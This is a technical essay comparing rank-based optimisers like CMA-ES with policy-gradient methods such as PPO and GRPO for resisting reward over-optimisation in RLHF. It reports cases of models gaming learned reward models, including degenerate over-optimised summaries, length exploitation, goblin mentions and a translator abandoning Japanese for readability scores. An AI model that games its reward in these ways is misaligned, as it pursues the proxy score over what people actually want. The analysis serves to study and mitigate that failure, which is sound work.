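# Does Rank-Based Selection Resist Reward Over-Optimisation Better Than Gradient Ascent on a Learned Reward Model?

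## Reward models, over-optimisation and the claim about ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards what people prefer when nobody can write the preference down as a formula. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, enough optimisation will produce answers that score highly but that people dislike. One proposed remedy is an optimiser that uses the order of the scores and ignores their size.

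### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. The result is the reference policy, where "policy" means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Annotators then pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r.

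The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. For responses A and B to one prompt:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 in A's favour means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and developers fix the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The size of a gap does carry information, because it estimates how lopsided the vote would be.

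In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

objective = average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the drift. It is the average, over responses drawn from the optimised policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the reference policy, and its unit is the nat. If the optimised policy gives only responses from the tenth of the reference distribution that the reward model scores highest, and keeps their relative proportions, each response becomes ten times likelier and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers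 close to those the reward model was trained on. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent systems omit the penalty.

The exact solution to the penalised objective depends directly on the size of the score, r. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With τ = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 5 points becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to the other responses, as it would be with a correct score.

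### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score. The gold reward is the true objective, which nobody ever observes, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Experimenters therefore need a stand-in for the gold reward, and can either collect fresh human judgements, which is expensive, or use a larger reward model in place of humans. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

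Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Lambert, in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores better even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

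Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of varying strength, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes summaries of a post by a man of 28 who wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics. One begins sensibly with "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time". The over-optimised policy produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of question marks and a profane plea for a change of "policy". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a lost job were similar, and also contained the misspelt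 "postponees".

A flawed proxy need not lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so picking the top-scoring response from ever larger samples can never systematically make things worse. Random noise is more harmful, but it may not cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward still rises. In their experiments it fell, and they attributed most of the fall to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model that has learned from short answers that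 longer is better keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### Three meanings of "gradient ascent on a reward model"

The phrase covers three procedures, and a comparison with ranking comes out differently for each.

Input-gradient ascent differentiates the reward model with respect to the input it scores. If the input is a list of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a wing or the numerical encoding of a molecule, the optimiser repeatedly computes the gradient of the score and takes a small step in the direction that increases it. This method is standard for continuous designs, but it follows every local variation in the learned score, including those that correspond to nothing real. Developers seldom train language models this way because text is made of discrete tokens, with no small step from one word to the next.

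A policy gradient needs no derivative of the reward model. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to a weight, its advantage:

update = average of (advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response)

In the simplest version, the advantage is the score minus a baseline, so a response 10 points above the baseline gets ten times the weight in the update of a response 1 point above it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline, and limits how far one update can move the policy. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), PPO set the standard template for RLHF on language models.

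A policy gradient method can also normalise the scores before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO needs no critic and that DeepSeek-R1 and other systems have used it. Language-model training today uses policy gradients both with and without this normalisation.

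In a hypothetical group of four responses, A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3, while D scores 10 in one case and 100 in the other. Each table cell gives the weight in the two cases.

| Response | Score minus group mean | Normalised score | Centred rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 / −25.5 | −0.85 / −0.60 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| B | −2 / −24.5 | −0.57 / −0.58 | −0.5 / −0.5 |
| C | −1 / −23.5 | −0.28 / −0.55 | +0.5 / +0.5 |
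| D | +6 / +73.5 | +1.70 / +1.73 | +1.5 / +1.5 |

With raw scores, the extreme value multiplies D's weight by twelve. Normalisation keeps D's weight almost unchanged, so GRPO already has much of the protection against a single outlier that people credit to ranking. But with normalisation, the outlier makes A, B and C nearly indistinguishable, and the update loses the information that C beat A. Ranking keeps that information and also pushes C up, whereas both other rules push it down.

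Multiplying every score by the same constant may matter little, even for methods that use raw scores. Gao and colleagues ran most of their policy-gradient experiments without a KL penalty, and they expected that rescaling the rewards in this way would have no effect, because the optimiser Adam adjusts its step to the typical size of the gradient. With a penalty, the scale does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. Ranking differs most from methods that use raw scores when some scores are inflated far more than others.

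### The claim in four premises

The argument for ranking needs all of the following to hold:

1. Over-optimisation comes partly from the size of the scores.
2. Rank-based updates do not depend on that size.
3. Discarding the size removes more harm than useful information.
4. The benefit survives hard optimisation.

The best direct evidence that the size of reward scores does harm comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to those it gave before PPO training. After one epoch on the raw score, the length-controlled win rate was 0.1%. It was 70.8% when they passed the score through an S-shaped curve centred on the score of a reference response and levelling off at 1. The curve preserves the order of all responses to any one prompt,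 so the higher win rate came from changing only the scale of the scores.

This does not show that ranks would have done the same. Rescaling the scores to the range 0 to 1 by their running minimum and maximum, which is linear at any given moment, reached 67.0%, so part of the gain may come from smaller rewards giving the KL penalty more relative weight. Standardising by the running mean and standard deviation failed (0.03%), as did clipping at one standard deviation from the running mean (0%). Both methods recompute their scale as the policy improves, and so does ranking within the current batch. Fu and colleagues also found a smaller benefit under GRPO and traced much of the effect to the critic, which very large rewards destabilise, so an optimiser without a critic has less to gain.

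Some reward-model failures don't depend on the size of the scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Ranking the answers by those scores would also have put the goblin and gremlin answers on top.

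Methods that use only the ranks of scores ignore the scores' size by construction. The best-known example is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which samples candidate solutions and moves towards the better ones. However, the size of a score can still matter before the candidates are ranked. If they are ranked by their average score over many prompts, one inflated score can raise a candidate's average and therefore its rank.

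Whether to discard the size of the gap between two rewards depends on how accurate it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 52% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. If the two responses are neighbours in the ranking, an update on ranks treats both gaps alike, so it can give as much weight to a near coin-toss as to a clear preference. This loses useful information if the reward model's gaps are accurate, but they often are not. Gao and colleagues labelled the better response of each pair as the winner however narrow its lead, and they had to recalibrate their proxy models afterwards because the scores no longer reflected the gold model's confidence. Liu and colleagues mention a common practice of using only the comparisons and rankings that a learned reward model induces.

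Survival under hard optimisation is the most doubtful of the four. A monotone transformation changes the scale of the scores but keeps their order, so the same response still scores highest. If that response is bad, an optimiser that has no KL penalty and runs to the end reaches it whether it uses scores or ranks. Ranking can change the path and speed of optimisation, and therefore what the policy looks like if training stops early.

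### What "resists better" could mean

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on checklist-based grades. In one run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A more resistant optimiser might reach a higher gold peak, reach it later, or lose less afterwards, and it can do one of these without the others.

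A higher peak is most valuable to developers who can measure quality well enough to stop optimising in time. The comparison data limit how high the peak can be. In an idealised model with independent, normally distributed gold rewards, Aouad and colleagues proved a ceiling on the gain that holds however a policy uses the data, including by ranking the scores. With 300,000 comparisons, every response eligible for every prompt and an ample KL budget, the ceiling is about 5.2 standard deviations of the gold reward. Doubling the comparisons raises it to about 5.3.

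For developers who cannot see the gold reward, a smaller fall matters more, because they will probably stop at the wrong moment.

A later peak is the weakest evidence, since a slow optimiser will also peak late if the horizontal axis counts training steps. Plotting against KL divergence does not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of n samples, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare different optimisers. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching the higher gold peak. In the same experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold reward levelled off sooner, and at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. A rank-based method could look resistant for the same reason, so a fair test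 has to compare gold reward at matched levels of proxy reward as well as at matched numbers of steps.

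## How CMA-ES uses ranks and what its invariance guarantees

For CMA-ES, there is a short proof of the second premise, that rank-based updates do not depend on the size of the scores. The proof depends on the details of the algorithm, because it would fail if any step used the scores for more than ranking.

CMA-ES tunes a list of n real numbers. A candidate is one setting of the list, and the algorithm's only outside input is each candidate's fitness, a single number it uses to compare candidates. When developers apply CMA-ES to a language model, the list usually holds adjustments to the model's weights. Each candidate is then a whole policy rather than a single response, and its fitness is typically the average reward of its responses.

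### One generation

The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over candidates, like a cloud of points, and moves it towards the better ones. The mean m is the centre of the cloud and the current best guess. The step size σ sets how widely the candidates spread. The n × n covariance matrix C makes the cloud long in some directions, narrow in others, and tilted where two numbers should change together. C starts as the identity matrix, so the cloud is round at first.

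Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, a tutorial by one of the algorithm's inventors, gives the steps below. He minimises a cost, while here a higher score is better. Each generation begins by sampling λ candidates:

x_k = m + σ·y_k, where y_k is a random draw from the normal distribution N(0, C)

By default λ is 4 + 3 ln n, with the logarithmic term rounded down. That makes 6 candidates when n is 2 and 26 when n is 1,800.

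The algorithm scores the candidates and sorts them from best to worst. From then on it uses only their places in that order. The better half receive fixed positive weights:

w_i = [ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i], divided by the sum of these terms over the better half

The weights depend on λ and on nothing else. With six candidates, first place gets 0.637, second place 0.285 and third place 0.078. Writing y(i) for the step that led to the candidate in place i, the mean moves as follows:

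ȳ = w_1·y(1) + w_2·y(2) + … over the better half

m ← m + σ·ȳ

Because the weights sum to one, the new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates.

The step size comes next. The algorithm keeps an "evolution path", p_σ, which is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)·p_σ + √(c_σ·(2 − c_σ)·μ_eff) · C^(−1/2)·ȳ

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)·(length of p_σ / E − 1)]

The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that moves in all directions count equally. The constants c_σ and d_σ depend on n and on the weights. μ_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and gives the effective number of candidates in the average (about 2 of the six). E is the average length the path would have if the ranking were random. When successive moves point the same way, the path grows longer than E and σ increases, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance.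 When the moves cancel out, σ decreases. The size of the fitness improvement does not enter this update.

Finally, the algorithm updates the shape of the cloud, using a second path without the correction for stretching:

p_c ← (1 − c_c)·p_c + √(c_c·(2 − c_c)·μ_eff)·ȳ

C ← (1 − c_1 − c_μ·Σw_i)·C + c_1·p_c·p_cᵀ + c_μ·Σ w_i·y(i)·y(i)ᵀ

The term with p_c lengthens the cloud along the path the mean has taken. The last term lengthens it along the steps of the good candidates. In Hansen's default settings, the sums over w_i in this formula also include the worse half of the candidates, with negative weights that narrow the cloud along their steps. These negative weights affect only C, so bad candidates never push the mean away, whereas a policy gradient makes responses with a negative advantage less likely.

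These formulas omit two safeguards, neither of which uses the scores. One pauses updates to the second path while σ is far too small, and the other keeps C a valid covariance matrix when some weights are negative.

### Why the score scale drops out

Hansen lists invariance to order-preserving transformations of the fitness among the algorithm's basic properties. The proof is by induction over generations.

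CMA-ES samples the same candidates whether it runs on a fitness f or on g(f), where g is any strictly increasing function, provided both runs have the same starting values and random draws. If the two runs have the same m, σ, C and paths at the start of a generation, they sample the same candidates. Their scores may differ, but g preserves every comparison and tie, so each candidate gets the same rank and weight in both runs. Every update formula then has the same inputs, so the runs also start the next generation with the same values. Since they began with the same values, they match in every generation.

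The function g may change from one generation to the next, because standard CMA-ES compares candidates only within a generation. If a reward model's scores drift upwards or spread out but the order within each generation stays the same, the run doesn't change. Some variants require g to stay the same for the whole run. For example, *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) includes elitism as an option, which carries the best solutions so far into later generations and so compares old scores with new ones.

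For a learned reward, the theorem implies that if the proxy fitness is a strictly increasing function of the gold fitness, however distorted, CMA-ES makes exactly the run it would have made on the gold fitness, so over-optimisation cannot occur. But the same function must relate the two for every policy the run compares. A reward model that overrates long answers fails this condition once it scores a long-winded policy above a better, more concise one.

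In practice, the size of the scores can still affect CMA-ES in several ways. Clipping is not strictly increasing, since it turns all scores beyond the limit into ties. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) compares CMA-ES with GRPO for robot control and, for both, clips the style score of each rollout (one attempt at a task) to limit the influence of extreme values. The clipping matters to CMA-ES because the fitness combines the style term with a penalty for a low success rate, so the relative size of the two terms affects the order of the candidates.

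Rounding can create ties too. The logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−r)) is strictly increasing mathematically, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model work, it rounds to exactly 1 for every score above about 6.3, so the best candidates tie.

Stopping rules are another exception. One rule Hansen suggests ends the run when the range of recent scores falls below a set tolerance, with 10⁻¹² as a cautious first guess. Two runs on differently scaled scores would then follow the same path, but one might stop earlier. If a developer stops the run once the proxy reward reaches a target, the stopping point also depends on the scale.

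### Six candidates and one outlier

Suppose six candidates score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 50. The table compares their z-scores with the weights CMA-ES gives them when it updates the mean, then repeats the comparison with 0.6 in place of 50.

| Score | Z-score when the top score is 50 | Z-score when the top score is 0.6 | CMA-ES weight in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.458 | −1.46 | 0 |
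| 0.2 | −0.453 | −0.88 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.447 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.442 | +0.29 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | −0.436 | +0.88 | 0.285 |
| 50 or 0.6 | +2.236 | +1.46 | 0.637 |

With 50 in the group, the standard deviation is 18.5, and the z-scores of the five ordinary candidates lie within about 0.02 of one another. Their order is preserved but has almost no effect on the update. Replacing 50 with 0.6 widens the gap between neighbouring z-scores from 0.005 to 0.59, more than a hundredfold. The outlier's z-score changes much less. No z-score in a group of six can exceed √5 (about 2.236), so raising the 50 to 5 million would leave the outlier's z-score almost unchanged.

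Ranking still gives the outlier 64% of the weight on the mean, more than twice the share of second place, and discards only the size of its lead. When that lead is small, ranking gives the top sample a larger share than z-scores do. With a top score of 0.6, for example, its share is 64% under CMA-ES and 56% of the positive weight under z-scores.

Suppose n is 2, the mean is at (0, 0), σ is 1 and the cloud is round. The candidate that scores 50 is at (1, 0), and those that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) respectively. CMA-ES moves the mean to about (0.56, 0.28). If this is the first generation, the evolution path has length 0.74, which is shorter than the expected 1.25, so σ falls to 0.88. The new mean, path length and σ would be the same if the top score were 0.6 instead of 50.

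Now suppose the score of 50 was a mistake and the candidate at (1, 0) deserved a 0. In the correct order it comes last, the others each move up a place, and the mean moves to about (−0.28, 0.56), at right angles to the move CMA-ES made. The size of the error made no difference because CMA-ES used only the ranks, but the incorrect ranking still moved the mean in the wrong direction.

The methods differ in how large a class of changes they ignore:

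| Change to all six scores | Score minus mean | Z-score | Rank weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by 10 | Ten times larger | Same | Same |
| Take the logarithm | Different | Different | Same |
| Reverse the order of the top two | Different | Different | Different |

Z-scores are invariant to affine changes (a shift plus a positive scaling). Ranks are invariant to every strictly increasing change, including those that stretch one part of the scale and compress another. For example, taking logarithms spreads the five lower z-scores over a range from about −0.90 to −0.11 but leaves the rank weights unchanged. A method that uses raw scores without subtracting the mean is invariant to even fewer changes. Adding a constant to the scores leaves its expected update unchanged but can make the update from any one sample noisier.

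### Ranking as a gradient on quantiles

CMA-ES is closely related to gradient ascent, although it never differentiates the fitness. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) used quantiles to define the objective that a rank-based method maximises. They did not use the average score over the search distribution because a few extreme values can dominate an average, and rescaling the scores changes it.

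For a candidate x, let q(x) be the share of the current search distribution that scores better than x. The best candidates have q near 0 and the worst have q near 1. A fixed function w, which never increases with q, turns this share into a weight W(x) = w(q(x)). One simple choice gives weight 1 to the top quarter and 0 to everything else, so a candidate in the top quarter has the same weight whether it scores 0.6 or 50.

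The method changes the search distribution to raise the average of W. It computes the gradient with the quantiles fixed at their values for the current distribution, then recomputes them from the new distribution after the step. If the quantiles changed with the distribution while the gradient was being computed, the average of W would stay constant and the gradient would be zero, because a quarter of any distribution is always in its own top quarter.

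The step follows the natural gradient, which gives the steepest rise for a given KL divergence between the old and new distributions, whereas an ordinary gradient gives the steepest rise for a given change in the parameters' numerical values. These are distributions over candidates, so when each candidate is a language model, this KL divergence is different from the one in an RLHF penalty, which measures a policy's drift from the reference policy.

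With N sampled candidates, the update becomes:

change in the distribution's parameters = step size × sum of (rank weight × natural gradient of the candidate's log-probability)

Ollivier and colleagues proved that as N grows without limit, this update converges with probability 1 to the exact natural-gradient step on the quantile objective. Others had earlier derived similar algorithms from the average raw score, then replaced the scores with ranks because ranks worked better. The theorem showed that this replacement changes the objective from the average raw score to the quantile objective.

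The proof does not give the sample size needed for a good approximation, and Ollivier and colleagues presume it is larger than those in common use. With six candidates, the approximation is rough. The best of six random draws falls outside the top sixth of the distribution about a third of the time, but still receives the full weight for first place.

The match with CMA-ES is also partial, because it holds only for a reduced version that updates the mean and the covariance at the same rate, without evolution paths or separate control of σ. The full algorithm uses different rates when the population is small relative to the number of parameters, and the theory does not cover its control of σ.

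The theory also guarantees that if w rewards a fixed top share, such as the best quarter, the cutoff score for that share never gets worse, provided the population is infinite and the steps are infinitesimal. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends this to finite steps, up to a step size of 1, for any objective. On a learned reward, however, the guarantee applies to the proxy, so it holds equally for a run that is over-optimising.

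The CMA-ES update has the same form as a policy gradient, with the rank weight in place of the advantage. Rank-based selection and gradient ascent therefore differ partly in how they transform the reward. Developers can choose this transformation separately from the optimiser. For example, a policy gradient can use ranked advantages, and an evolution strategy can use z-scores.

If CMA-ES over-optimises less than GRPO in some experiment, ranking is only one possible reason, because the two methods also differ in other ways. CMA-ES varies the parameters and receives one number for each candidate. GRPO varies the outputs and, as *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* points out, uses the policy's log-probabilities to assign credit to individual actions.

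### How many parameters CMA-ES can tune

Sorting the candidates takes almost no computing time. CMA-ES uses most of its memory and computing time on the covariance matrix, which has n² entries for n parameters. For 1,800 parameters that is 3.2 million numbers, or about 13 megabytes at four bytes each. For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model it would be about 200 exabytes. The computing time per candidate also grows with n².

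Some versions of CMA-ES save computation and memory by restricting the shape of the cloud. A diagonal matrix stores only n numbers but cannot represent the cloud's tilt. According to the website *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, starting a run with a diagonal matrix may help above about a hundred dimensions. *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* (Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer, 2017) replaces the matrix with a small set of direction vectors, using 31 for 8,192 parameters, the largest problem tested. This method always ran faster than the full-matrix version, sometimes a hundredfold, and often needed fewer evaluations. Both versions remain invariant to the score scale because they still use only the candidates' ranks.

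Even with less storage, CMA-ES needs many evaluations. According to Hansen, on the simplest test problem, a smooth round bowl, a well-tuned evolution strategy shrinks its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every n evaluations, where n is the number of parameters. At that rate, getting ten times closer to the optimum takes about 9n evaluations, which is roughly 17,000 for 1,800 parameters and more than 60 billion for 7 billion parameters. Developers who use CMA-ES on large models therefore reduce n first, although real tasks may need fewer evaluations than these figures because they may depend on far fewer directions than they have parameters.

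Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) used CMA-ES to tune language models in *ESSA*. They added small low-rank matrices to the attention layers and fine-tuned them on example answers. They then split each matrix into directions and strengths (a singular value decomposition), froze the directions, and used CMA-ES to tune only the strengths. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this left about 1,800 numbers to tune. The search can reach only policies that differ from the fine-tuned model in those numbers. This restriction could limit over-optimisation regardless of how the optimiser uses the scores.

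Even with only 1,800 parameters, C changes very little over a few dozen generations. With Hansen's default settings, its two learning rates add up to about four millionths per generation, so the cloud stays nearly round. Korotyshova and colleagues also tried a plain evolution strategy that always uses a round cloud. It reached the highest final accuracy of the gradient-free methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but they kept CMA-ES because it improved faster early on.

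## What is ranked and against which comparison group

The invariance proof for CMA-ES covers changes to a candidate's fitness. When that fitness is an average of the reward model's scores over many prompts, it depends on the size of every score, so the second premise can hold for the fitness without holding for the scores.

### Averaging before ranking

Suppose two policies answer the same 100 prompts. Policy A scores 1 on every prompt. Policy B scores 0.5 on 99 prompts and 100 on the last one.

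| Basis of comparison | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.00 | 1.495 | B |
| Mean of r/(1 + r) | 0.50 | 0.34 | A |
| Prompts won | 99 | 1 | A |

For positive scores, r/(1 + r) is strictly increasing, so it keeps the order of the responses to each prompt. But it reverses the order of the two policies, because it shrinks the 100 to 0.99 and the 0.5 only to 0.33. B wins on raw scores whenever its one exceptional score is above 50.5, but it cannot win on squashed scores, however high that score is.

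Korotyshova and colleagues ran CMA-ES against learned reward models and ranked candidates by their total reward over a batch of prompts, 100 in some of the runs on the preference dataset HelpSteer2. In a batch of 100, an error of one point in a single score moves the mean by 0.01. An error that small doesn't affect the ranking while candidates' means differ by much more, but it can decide the order once the search has narrowed and the candidates are nearly alike. A larger batch reduces the effect of an isolated error, but not of one that recurs on the same share of prompts.

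Averaging scores across prompts also assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same on every prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, checked this by using a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness to score 100 reference-policy responses to each of ten prompts. They plotted each response's score against its rank and found that the relation differed from prompt to prompt. A gap in score that separates an average response from an excellent one on the first prompt may therefore mean much less on the second. Averaging gives the most influence to the prompts with the widest spread of scores.

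If every candidate answers the same prompts, adding a constant to all scores for one prompt does not change the ranking, since it shifts every mean equally. If candidates answer different prompts, one can win because the reward model adds a larger constant to the scores for its prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not prevent this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Ranking within each prompt

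A developer can avoid these problems by ranking the candidates' responses separately for each prompt, averaging each candidate's ranks, and using that average as its fitness in CMA-ES. In the example, this puts A first. The averages stay the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores, even if the change differs between prompts.

Whether A should win depends on whether the score of 100 is correct. Ranking within prompts removes the score's influence, which helps if the score is an error. But if it is correct, for instance because A gives dangerous medical advice on that prompt and B does not, ranking discards the most important fact about the two policies.

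A candidate's average place also depends on the other candidates in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on three of five prompts, and then a third candidate, C, is added. C comes last on those three prompts, and the order on the other two is B, C, A. A's places are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 1.8, while B's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.6. Adding C has moved B ahead of A, although the scores of A and B have not changed. If candidates were compared by mean score, adding C would not change the order of A and B. In CMA-ES the other candidates are random draws, so this dependence adds noise to the selection.

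A policy gradient avoids the problem of combining prompts, because it gives weights to responses and never has to rank whole policies. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's normalised scores with ranks. For each prompt, the method samples G responses and sets

advantage = 2 − (place − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

With eight responses, the best gets 2, the next 1.43, and so on in equal steps down to −2. The ranking comes before any averaging over prompts, so these updates are unaffected by a wider class of reward-model distortions than CMA-ES is when it ranks by mean fitness.

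### Adding a KL penalty or a second reward

Scale returns when the developer adds another quantity to the reward before ranking. Suppose two candidate policies have mean rewards of 2 and 1, and their KL divergences from the reference policy are 10 and 2 nats. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat:

| Rewards | First candidate | Second candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | First |
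| Halved | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | Second |

Here even a linear rescaling of the reward reverses the order if the factor is below 0.8. CMA-ES accepts only one number per candidate, so a KL penalty has to go into the fitness. If the developer instead sets a KL limit of 5 nats, placing every candidate beyond it last and ranking the rest by reward alone, the second candidate wins at every reward scale.

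Policy gradient methods leave more choice about what to rank. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) note in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, put it in the reward, as PPO does, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so a response that had become e⁵⁰ times more likely lost only 0.005 points. Ranking responses by reward minus this penalty would make their order depend on the reward scale again.

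Choi and colleagues rank only the rewards and apply the penalty separately, which preserves the invariance. The range of the rank weights then determines the penalty's relative influence. With eight responses, weights from 2 to −2 typically have a root mean square about 31% larger than that of z-scores, so the same penalty coefficient restrains the policy less.

The same difficulty arises when several rewards are added together. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses GRPO when developers sum several rewards and normalise the total, and proves that the rewards with the largest spread dominate. By its formula, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Rescaling only one reward can also change which response has the higher total.

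In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured readability and the other, BLEURT, measured accuracy. Under GRPO, the model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation from a model trained with separately normalised rewards scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

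Ranking the outputs by total reward would not have helped, because the English sentence has the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09. Ranking them separately on each reward gives a tie, with one win each. Ichihara and colleagues improved on ordinary GRPO without ranking, by normalising each reward before adding them instead of after. A judge model preferred their trained model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% under ordinary GRPO.

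### A fixed or a moving comparison group

A rank needs a comparison group, and ranked rewards come in two kinds that behave very differently late in training. The current-group rank, which Choi and colleagues use, compares a response with others sampled at the same step. The reference quantile compares it with responses from the reference policy:

q = share of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower

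A tie in reward scores counts as half a win when calculating q. Balashankar and colleagues showed that q lies between 0 and 1, does not change when a strictly increasing function is applied to the scores, and is uniformly distributed for responses from the reference policy if there are no ties. A policy's average q is its win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model.

Because the reference group never changes, q levels off. A response that beats 99% of the reference responses can gain at most 0.01, however high its raw score goes. The current-group rank has no such limit, because the other responses improve too. In the table, four responses to one prompt have quantiles of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 early in training, and 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 late in training.

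| Response | Quantile minus group mean, early | Quantile minus group mean, late | Current-group rank weight, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −0.30 | −0.015 | −2 |
| Third | −0.10 | −0.005 | −0.67 |
| Second | +0.10 | +0.005 | +0.67 |
| Best | +0.30 | +0.015 | +2 |

The differences in quantile shrink twentyfold, while the rank weights stay the same. Z-scores also stay the same, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the late differences back up to their early size. GRPO would therefore undo the levelling off of reference quantiles, and so would CMA-ES, which ranks the candidates' mean quantiles again in every generation.

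The fixed scale also makes KL penalty coefficients comparable across reward models. Balashankar and colleagues proved that, if no two responses tie, the best policy's win rate and KL divergence depend on the penalty coefficient but not on the reward model or the reference policy. With a coefficient of 0.1, their formulas give a win rate of 90% and a divergence of 1.3 nats. On raw scores, the same coefficient might be strict for one reward model and negligible for another.

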